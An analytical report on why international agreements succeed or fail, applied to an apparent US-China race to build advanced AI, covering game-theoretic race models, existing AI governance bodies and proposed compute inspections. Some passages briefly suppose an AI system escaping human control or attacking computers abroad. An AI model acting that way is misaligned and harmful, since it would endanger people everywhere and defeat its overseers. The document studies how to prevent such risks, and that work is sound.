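Agreements did best where somebody could punish a violator and would gain by doing it. Rival navies would have responded to a violation by building more ships to protect themselves, and ports that detained noncompliant tankers kept their own beaches clean. Nobody had a comparable reason to act under the Biological Weapons Convention, the climate treaties or the limits on tanker discharges. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception. Its members punish violators mildly, yet inspectors confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. Most of the countries that owned the weapons had already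 decided they could do without them.

How easily violations can be detected separates the successes from the failures almost as well. No agreement in the table clearly succeeded where violations were hard to see. The ozone treaty comes closest to being an exception, because it survived even though illegal CFC-11 from China took about six years to trace. But many violations continued even though they were easy to see. Anyone can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, and inspectors caught North Korea in 1992.

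The value of a secret lead helps separate successes from failures among the weapons cases but not the others, since secretly dumping oil, for example, gives nobody a decisive advantage. That value was highest for the atomic bomb. The Baruch Plan failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has done better, let the five states that had bombs keep them. This is probably the most important column for technology races, although it has the fewest cases.

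The ability to adapt an agreement has mixed effects. States often moved their competition into whatever an agreement left out, such as cruisers, extra warheads or risky loans, so an agreement that cannot be extended will lose some of its value. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a 2025 *Nature* comment in which Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argue that many environmental treaties were designed for more manageable problems and are now stuck. But governments can use flexibility to loosen the rules, as the United States is doing with bank capital. The battleship limits lasted 14 years, even though states took eight of those years to extend limits to cruisers.

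The number of essential states explains surprisingly little. Agreement on missiles and the Baruch Plan each depended on two states, but only the missile negotiations succeeded. The type of game also explains little, since prisoner's dilemmas appear among both the best and the worst results. Side payments were important for ozone, but tanker owners fitted expensive equipment without any, and North Korea built a bomb even though it had accepted fuel oil.

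### Three conjectures against the record

The treaties on nuclear weapons, ozone and climate all sought to include every country, even those most tempted to cheat. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal had expected states to restrict membership when the temptation to cheat is strong, but that prediction failed in these cases, as it did in their own case studies. The Basel Committee began as a small group, but its members wanted outsiders to copy its rules.

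Koremenos and colleagues also expected more centralisation, especially in gathering information, when states find it harder to see what others are doing, and they found support in two of three tests. The cases in the table partly fit this pattern. States needed no agency to monitor battleships and missile silos, but they created agencies for nuclear plants and chemical factories, which outsiders cannot easily judge. Biological weapons are even harder to see, yet their treaty has about four staff. Centralisation therefore seems to rise and then fall as activities become harder to observe. States pay for inspectors when outside observation is not enough, but only if the inspectors can determine whether a state is complying without learning too much else. The political scientist Dai adds that treaty regimes vary enormously in how they collect information about compliance, and that theorists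 long neglected this variation.

The conjecture that uncertainty about an agreement's effects leads to flexible rules held in all five of its tests in the original project. It fits the ozone treaty, whose members could tighten the timetable as the science improved, and the Paris Agreement, whose members choose their own targets. The ozone treaty worked and the Paris Agreement has not done nearly enough, so the conjecture is better at predicting which rules states will write than whether those rules will work. Mitchell and Keilbach, two contributors to the project, also pointed out that rigid rules have advantages when each side's benefit depends on the other doing exactly what it promised. This describes arms treaties fairly well, and those treaties set precise ceilings.

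The conjectures are hard to test because states can address the same problem with different designs. States that disagree over who gets what can bring in more members, cover more issues or loosen the rules, and Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not predict which they will choose. If states don't adopt the remedy a conjecture predicts, the conjecture may be wrong, or they may have used another remedy instead.

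### What 224 studies found

Case studies dominate this subject, and scholars tend to pick interesting cases. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using methods from medical research. They screened about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties statistically. Only 82 reported enough detail to combine in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier.

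Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security), the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. Some results were perverse. Studies associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature associated with better treaty results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, concludes that future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement. Trade and finance treaties did well with or without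 formal enforcement, perhaps because a country that loses exports can retaliate by raising its own tariffs.

The finding on transparency does not necessarily contradict the table, in which easy detection goes with success, because many transparency procedures rely on governments to report on themselves. In the successful cases, outsiders could usually observe directly whether governments were complying, and somebody was ready to act on what they saw.

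Smaller negotiating forums also did better. Poirier, quoted in Nautilus, suggests that members of a small group may already think alike, in which case size is not the cause. The review also found larger effects when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing rather than its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this may mean that negotiating changes how governments behave before the law binds them. It could equally mean that governments sign when they are about to change anyway.

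To compare outcomes as different as child deaths and tariffs, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The score measures how confident one can be that a treaty had an effect, but not how large the effect was. An effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 scores 2, and so does an effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.5. An average for a whole field also hides the difference between the ozone and climate treaties.

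The review provides very little evidence about arms control. It included only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes every missile agreement between Washington and Moscow. Statistical studies also need many comparable cases, with some states inside the treaty and others outside, and the five-power naval treaty of 1922 doesn't provide them. A few security treaties could therefore have mattered enormously even though the review found no measurable effect for them.

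### Help or punish?

Scholars already disagreed in the 1990s about whether treaties need enforcement. The lawyers Chayes and Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments seldom set out to break a treaty, since they negotiate it carefully and would not normally agree to something against their interests. They added that once a treaty is in force, officials follow it as they follow other rules, because they don't have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation.

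On their account, most apparent violations have more innocent causes. Treaty language is often ambiguous. SALT I forbade deliberate concealment, for example, but in the 1970s the United States put shelters over missile silos during building work. Some governments also lack the means to comply. Four years after the ozone treaty was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their use of CFCs, and most of the others were developing countries that did not have the data. Even capable governments can fail to control private firms, as when suppliers in the United States and West Germany sold to Iraq's nuclear programme. Big social or economic changes also take time.

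If that is right, a violator usually needs money, advice or a clearer rule. Chayes and Chayes thought sanctions were expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They also thought a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, high enough to protect what its members care about.

They called the tendency to comply an assumption, since nobody can count all the occasions on which states might have broken their word. They also conceded that a treaty can fail even when states comply with it. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but whale numbers collapsed because the quotas were too high.

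Downs and colleagues base their reply on this gap. They compare treaties to a school orchestra, which may still make few mistakes after cutting its rehearsals because it has switched to easier music. States also choose which agreements to make. If they avoid those they would be tempted to break, compliance will be high and enforcement will look unnecessary.

We therefore need to know a treaty's depth of cooperation, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a country that emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant would have cut this to 92 anyway, a treaty that requires 90 has a depth of 2 tonnes, not 10. Russia's target under the Kyoto Protocol had no depth.

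Their model shows why deeper agreements need stronger punishment. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a number of periods. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut. But the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. Even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs chosen for the model, but deeper cooperation needs stronger punishment in prisoner's dilemmas generally.

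Their best evidence comes from trade. Under the old trade agreement, a country accused of a violation could block the ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. When members agreed on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation almost automatic. Governments had broken the earlier rules to please farmers and manufacturers, with measures such as American sugar quotas and Japanese limits on beef imports, so technical advice would not have stopped them.

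Their evidence on arms is weaker. They cite the *Yamato*, which Japan began after the naval limits had lapsed. They play down the deep missile cuts of 1987 and 1991 because the Soviet system was about to disappear, though nobody in 1987 knew that. They also cite the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which weighed almost 36,000 tons under a treaty that allowed 33,000. But the US Navy justified the excess with a clause that permitted 3,000 extra tons of protection on rebuilt ships, which is the kind of ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe.

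They also judged the ozone treaty shallow, partly because most of the early cuts came before ratification. But they were writing in 1996, before developing countries had to cut anything. Those later cuts were deeper by the definition they used, and members secured them with both money and trade restrictions.

The ozone treaty suggests that assistance and threats suit different states. Money helped governments that were willing to comply but poor, while Russia needed both money and a threat. If a government wants what the treaty forbids, assistance may help it cheat, as access to nuclear technology helped Iraq. Chayes and Chayes's explanations for noncompliance, which are unclear terms, too little time and limited capacity, also fail in some rich countries. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly written and gave its European members enough time, and governments with more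 capacity did not comply any better.

Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic politics and new ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Cheap solar power since then fits this well. They study enforcement anyway because they think governments know much less about how to bring about such changes on purpose.

### Would they have done it anyway?

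Depth is hard to measure because nobody observes what a state would have done without the treaty. Comparing members with non-members can mislead badly if states that would keep the rule anyway are more likely to join, which is called a selection effect. Suppose 60 of 100 states would keep a rule anyway and 40 would not. If 55 of the 60 join the treaty and only 5 of the 40 do, then 92 per cent of members keep the rule, compared with 12.5 per cent of non-members, even though the treaty has changed no state's behaviour.

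The best-known argument about whether international commitments change what governments do concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions, or to run several exchange rates at once, without the fund's approval. Members can put off this promise for as long as they like, so researchers can compare those that have made it with those that have not. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) found that governments that had accepted were less likely to impose restrictions, even after allowing for economic conditions. These governments seemed to care about their reputations, especially when neighbouring countries were complying.

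Von Stein (2005) reanalysed the case in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. A government may accept Article VIII because it is determined to keep its economy open, a motive that no data set records. The IMF also discouraged governments from accepting until their policies were ready. When von Stein used a statistical model designed to account for such unmeasured causes, most of the treaty's effect disappeared. The promise mainly separated governments that were likely to comply from the rest.

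Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. They also objected that the model relied on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured causes are distributed. So they matched governments that had accepted with similar ones that had not, and again found an effect. Matching avoids those assumptions but, unlike the model, cannot adjust for unmeasured causes, and the dispute remains open.

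Research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same problem. Sceptics say states join because they do not want the bomb, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that statistical studies have reached different results. The effect Fuhrmann and Lupu found in 2016 depends on a correction for selection, which rests on assumptions like those in the IMF debate.

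Screening may still be useful. In the assurance game described earlier, a state holds back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If one state's joining a treaty with inspections raises its neighbour's estimate from 40 to 80 per cent, the neighbour will now hold back, even though the state that joined would have held back anyway. This works only if joining is harder for a state that means to cheat. Chayes and Chayes admit that some governments sign human rights treaties to please an audience, with little intention of keeping them, and others learn almost nothing from such a signature.

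### Power and easy problems

Realists can accept nearly all of this and still say that institutions matter little, because powerful states get the rules they want and the rules work when the problem is easy. *Hegemonic Globalization*, by Broner, Martin and colleagues, gives the argument about power an economic basis. In their theory, countries trade more when their policies are alike, so a dominant state has good reason to align other countries' policies with its own. The bank capital rules spread from New York and London roughly in this way.

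The tanker rules are the best evidence against the strong version of this view. The discharge limits were far cheaper to obey than the equipment rules, yet they did not work better, as they should have if success depended only on how easy the problem was. However, governments adopted the equipment rules under American pressure, so the comparison shows that a rule's design affects what powerful states can achieve, but doesn't show that design can replace power.

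The bans on chemical and biological weapons provide similar but weaker evidence. The biological ban was easier to sign, but the chemical ban has worked better. Bulk chemicals are also easier to find than germs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the chemical ban's inspectors contributed.

Ozone depletion and climate change differ in too many ways, above all in cost, for a clean comparison of their treaties. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) allow a closer comparison because both the Kyoto Protocol and the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, covered them. The Montreal Protocol did better, but it had the advantage of acting later, when companies had substitutes to sell.

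These pairs cannot show that a well-designed institution will hold a great power to a limit it has decided to abandon. Japan left the naval treaties, the Soviet Union ignored the biological convention, and the United States left the ABM Treaty and obtained an exemption from the minimum tax. Better detection would have exposed the Soviet programme sooner, but the other departures were open. The pairs also include only agreements that the leading powers were willing to sign. The Baruch Plan, the only case in the table that a leading power blocked at the outset, proposed the strongest enforcement.

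## The AI race and the institutions built so far

In 1946 the United States had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union was working on one, and neither would stop first. Governments face a similar choice over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), except that private companies develop most of it. The companies that build the most capable systems, often called frontier labs, are mainly American and Chinese. The first lab to build a more capable system wins customers, and its government may gain a military advantage. But if a system escaped human control, it could harm people everywhere, including those whose governments and companies had been careful.

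### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

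A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. To the team, a rival's safe win is as good as its own when e is 0 and as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other can overtake it by going slightly below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the hostility between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level (or 1, if Δ/e is larger). With full hostility (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

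Teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, behave more cautiously. Cutting safety a little then improves a team's odds only a little, whereas in a race that both know to be level it decides the outcome. With n teams, each chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e). These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

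| Teams | Hostility (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more hostility between them make a disaster more likely, and a wider range of skill makes it less likely. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. If teams already know their own capability, telling them about their rivals' raises the risk in the last row but lowers it in the third.

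This result may not apply to the inspections and data exchanges that helped in earlier cases, although it seems to count against them. The teams in the model cannot make an agreement, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Governments that have promised restraint can also use it to check whether they are all keeping the promise.

### Leads, shared knowledge and shared benefits

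Many American officials want a large lead over China, and the model partly supports this view, since a team that is far ahead has time to take precautions. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe examined this argument in a 2022 paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*. A lead can make the leader more careful, but it can also tempt the state behind to gamble, because cutting corners may be its only chance of catching up. A lead therefore helps only if the leader uses it to improve safety and the laggard doesn't take more risks in response.

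In the laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk borne only by the player who chose it, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and attitudes to risk all helped drive unsafe choices. The experiment therefore leaves out the harm that a failed AI system could do to everyone else.

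Teams can move faster by skipping precautions, but the risk of exposure can offset that advantage. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that divide a benefit in each round in proportion to their speed. Suppose the benefit is 4, precautions reduce a team's share by 1, and a careless team moves three times as fast as a careful one. Two careful teams get 1 each. A careless team facing a careful one gets 3, or nothing if exposed. Leaving aside the prize for finishing first, the careless team would get more on average by being careful once the chance of exposure passes two thirds.

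In 2023, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager returned to the question of information and found that more of it does not always make a race riskier. Sharing research has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of three competing labs. In the model, labs that publish every finding immediately slow to the pace they would choose together, because none can get ahead and each bears the full extra danger its research creates. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late and keep some work private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

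In this model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all labs followed the same rule on how much computing power goes into research, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 per cent. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partially. The 75 per cent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

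Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies accepted safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties, doesn't limit how fast they develop AI and covers only American companies. In the model, racing labs would still face a 54 per cent risk even if every lab had to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent.

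Sharing the benefits reduces the risk by lowering e, the hostility between teams. In the table above, halving hostility between two teams that know each other's capability cuts the risk from 67 to 42 per cent. A government could try to lower hostility by promising its rival a share of whatever advanced AI produces. But it would have to keep that promise after winning, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes.

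### Which game are the United States and China playing?

A 2025 paper by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, treats the race to build AI that matches human abilities as a prisoner's dilemma. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap*, published the same year, that it is closer to an assurance game. They reason that if advanced AI is powerful enough to be worth racing for, it is also dangerous enough that both countries should prefer a mutual halt to winning.

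The two views differ mainly on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state gets 5 for going ahead alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both go ahead and 0 if it alone holds back. Suppose going ahead also carries a risk of disaster that leaves both states with 0. Once that risk exceeds 40 per cent, going ahead alone is worth less on average than the 3 from both holding back, and the game becomes an assurance game. If a disaster leaves both states with −10 instead of 0, the threshold falls to about 13 per cent.

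These figures assume that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer brings a 30 per cent risk of the −10 disaster and two bring 40 per cent, each state does better by holding back, even when the other races. In that case there is no dilemma, and governments would mainly need convincing evidence of the danger.

Two governments that estimate the risk differently have different incentives. If one puts it at 5 per cent and the other at 50, the first will go ahead whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, may go ahead too. An agreed scientific assessment could therefore change behaviour without enforcement, but only if it raised the sceptical government's estimate enough that it would no longer go ahead regardless.

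Others doubt that this is a two-player race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese government drive to reach superintelligence first, and that talk of a race could create one. Companies also compete with others in their own country, so a deal between Washington and Beijing would not by itself slow them down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build general AI, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But most had no realistic chance of leading, and the cost of computing power has since narrowed the field. The paper also warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

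American policy currently fits the prisoner's dilemma best. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that President Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in AI. But such statements, like arms build-ups, don't show whether a government wants to dominate or only fears losing.

### What the existing bodies can do

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most advanced systems could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans, to set their own limits on risk, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below those limits. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to investment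 and access, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. None of these summits created a treaty or a permanent secretariat.

The summits did lead several governments to set up institutes that test AI models. In November 2024, these institutes formed a network with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. China is not a member. The network lets specialists compare methods, which helps with the coordination problem of agreeing on how to measure a dangerous ability. The British and American institutes test some models before release, but they rely on agreements with the companies and cannot stop a release.

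The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual global dialogue in August 2025. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and benefits but does not recommend policies, and its mandate excludes military uses. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel could help governments form similar estimates of the danger, but its findings are less likely to persuade a government that rejects the panel.

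The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must offer people a way to complain. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. Governments report on their own compliance. The convention exempts national security and leaves out defence, where a race between states would be most intense.

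In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with its headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI.

| Body | Can require | Can check | Can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Network of safety institutes | Nothing | Models that companies let its members test | Nothing |
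| UN panel and dialogue | Nothing | Published research | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights safeguards, from members | Members' own reports | Nothing |
| China's organisation, as proposed in 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No defined duties | Nothing | Nothing |

The European Union's AI Act goes much further. It requires companies that sell the most capable models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. EU officials can demand documents, test the models and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. This is the kind of market power that Drezner describes. But the Act does not cover military systems, and it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside Europe.

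### The G20 and national sovereignty

The American government opposes new international bodies for AI. Before ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, met in North Carolina on 1 September 2026, a White House official said the United States would ask them not to create any. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that Washington was trying to prevent bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred. Canada argued for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The ministers' statement that month affirmed national sovereignty over AI.

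The G20 cannot compel anyone, but governments may cite its wording when they refuse stronger measures. A sovereign state can agree to inspections, as every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has done. But sovereignty also means that a majority cannot impose inspections on a state that refuses, which is the same obstacle the Baruch Plan met.

A serious argument for the American position is that a global body might slow companies that obey its rules while rivals secretly ignored them, and the history of biological weapons shows that this can happen. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that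 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that he opposed global rules that could stifle AI, though he also said that its harmful elements needed careful management. But refusing to build any means of checking compliance also makes it impossible to find out whether a rival would comply.

China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Its foreign ministry also wants to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN gives every country a voice, including those without frontier labs. China can also win the support of many developing countries there, and global rules that slowed the leader would help a country trying to catch up. These strategic motives don't mean that China's safety concerns are insincere.

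For many developing countries, the immediate problem is exclusion. A UN advisory group found in 2024 that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries had taken part in all of them. These governments often ask for computing power, training and data before they ask for safety rules, much as states without nuclear weapons sought civilian nuclear technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also have reason to care about safety, because they would suffer from an accident they didn't cause.

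Their interests differ. In November 2026, India joined the United States and eight other countries in signing a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). The Russian state news agency Sputnik lists the other signatories as Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles over AI. The group is the kind of small club that Koremenos and colleagues expected, and it leaves out China, its members' main rival.

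### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, have begun to talk directly about AI. They held their first dialogue on it during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

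*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The United States promises another exchange "by November 2026", and China promises one "in November 2026".

Neither text defines an incident. Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) stress in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, that the two governments should get used to talking before an emergency.

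The channel could still be useful in an assurance game. If an AI system built in one country began attacking computers in the other, a quick call might stop the victim from treating an accident as an act of war. But the calling government would have to admit that its safeguards had failed, which might reveal how advanced its systems were. The channel also gives no warning of a deliberate attempt to get ahead, since the government making that attempt would not report it.

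Bessent set out more ambitious plans in a speech on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

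The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but mentions no specific mechanism. Neither account describes a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November round took place in any form beyond the leaders' conversation.

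Bessent described one firmer result, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But according to AsiaOne, he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others of "major" military actions or operations, which would leave out a great deal. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. People outside a command centre can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation.

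Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, writing after the leaders' meeting in May, were more hopeful about long-term cooperation. Regular contact may at least show each government how the other judges the danger, which affects both sides' incentives.

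### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to reach a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control.

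Britain has worked with both camps. It invited China to Bletchley Park in 2023 despite some allies' doubts, but refused to sign the Paris declaration and joined the San Francisco group. Burnham has suggested that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI. That could avoid putting British companies at a disadvantage, but it also means Britain does not yet have rules of its own that other countries might copy.

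The compact is still a proposal. G20 members decide by consensus, and the United States has asked them not to build new institutions for AI. A statement that humans must keep control might pass, since American and Chinese leaders have both used similar language. Disclosure would be harder to agree on, because a government that reports a dangerous ability also tells its rivals what is possible. Independent checks would do the most to show whether members were keeping their promises, but they would require inspectors, and the countries with the leading labs would have to let those inspectors in.

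## Stronger institutions proposed for AI, and whether they could be verified

Researchers have proposed AI institutions that would go much further than any that governments have built so far, with inspectors, trade penalties or a ban on the largest projects. Most of these designs regulate compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, because it comes mainly from specialised chips that can be counted. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, the leading type in 2023, could perform that many in about a month.

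| Design | Members | Rule | Checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Most states, including those with frontier labs | Safety standards for large AI projects | International inspectors in labs and data centres | Referral to the Security Council, loss of access to chips |
| Certification of countries | A few states at first, then any that qualify | Each country licenses large models, AI firms and data centres | International auditors assess national regulators | No AI trade with members |
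| Compute treaty | The United States, China and the chip-making countries at least | No training above an agreed size | Chip registry, inspections, meters in chips | Chips that stop working, seizures, fines |
| Joint project | States that pay for it | In the strictest version, nobody else may build the most advanced AI | Members' staff work inside it, and inspectors watch outsiders | Exclusion from its results |

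### Inspectors for AI labs

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency's inspectors would audit any project above a certain size and test whether it met safety standards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a fuller plan by the researcher Haydn Belfield, which adds an agreement on chips similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the agreement followed the nuclear bargain closely, states would accept inspections in return for advanced chips.

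IAEA inspectors mainly visit countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers all want those countries to keep that promise. An AI inspectorate would have to visit the great powers' own laboratories. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out that those powers' interests diverge much more over AI, and that some might use inspections to learn about a rival's best companies. The United States and China could also veto any Security Council punishment.

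### Certifying countries, as in aviation

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation that would certify countries rather than companies and leave most inspections to national regulators. To qualify, a country might have to license every model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Firms would describe their data and hardware to the regulator before training began, and data centres would turn away unlicensed customers. A country that could not afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms.

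Members would not sell chips to uncertified countries or import products made with AI from those countries. Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits countries' safety regulators but cannot ground an aircraft, though its members can close their airspace or airports to another country's airlines. In 2015 its auditors reported serious weaknesses in Thailand's oversight of its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped approving new Thai flights, Thailand created a new regulator, and the agency lifted its warning in 2017.

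Certification still depends on an honest domestic regulator. Most countries had trusted the American authorities' approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and those authorities had left much of the checking to Boeing. But each country could protect itself by grounding the aircraft without an international vote. After two crashes killed 346 people, China did so in March 2019, and the United States followed two days later.

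Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an offender would then risk its own certificate, so punishment would be the default and governments would have to act together to avoid it. But the researchers warn that if an important market left, others might follow. The American exemption from the minimum tax suggests how that could begin.

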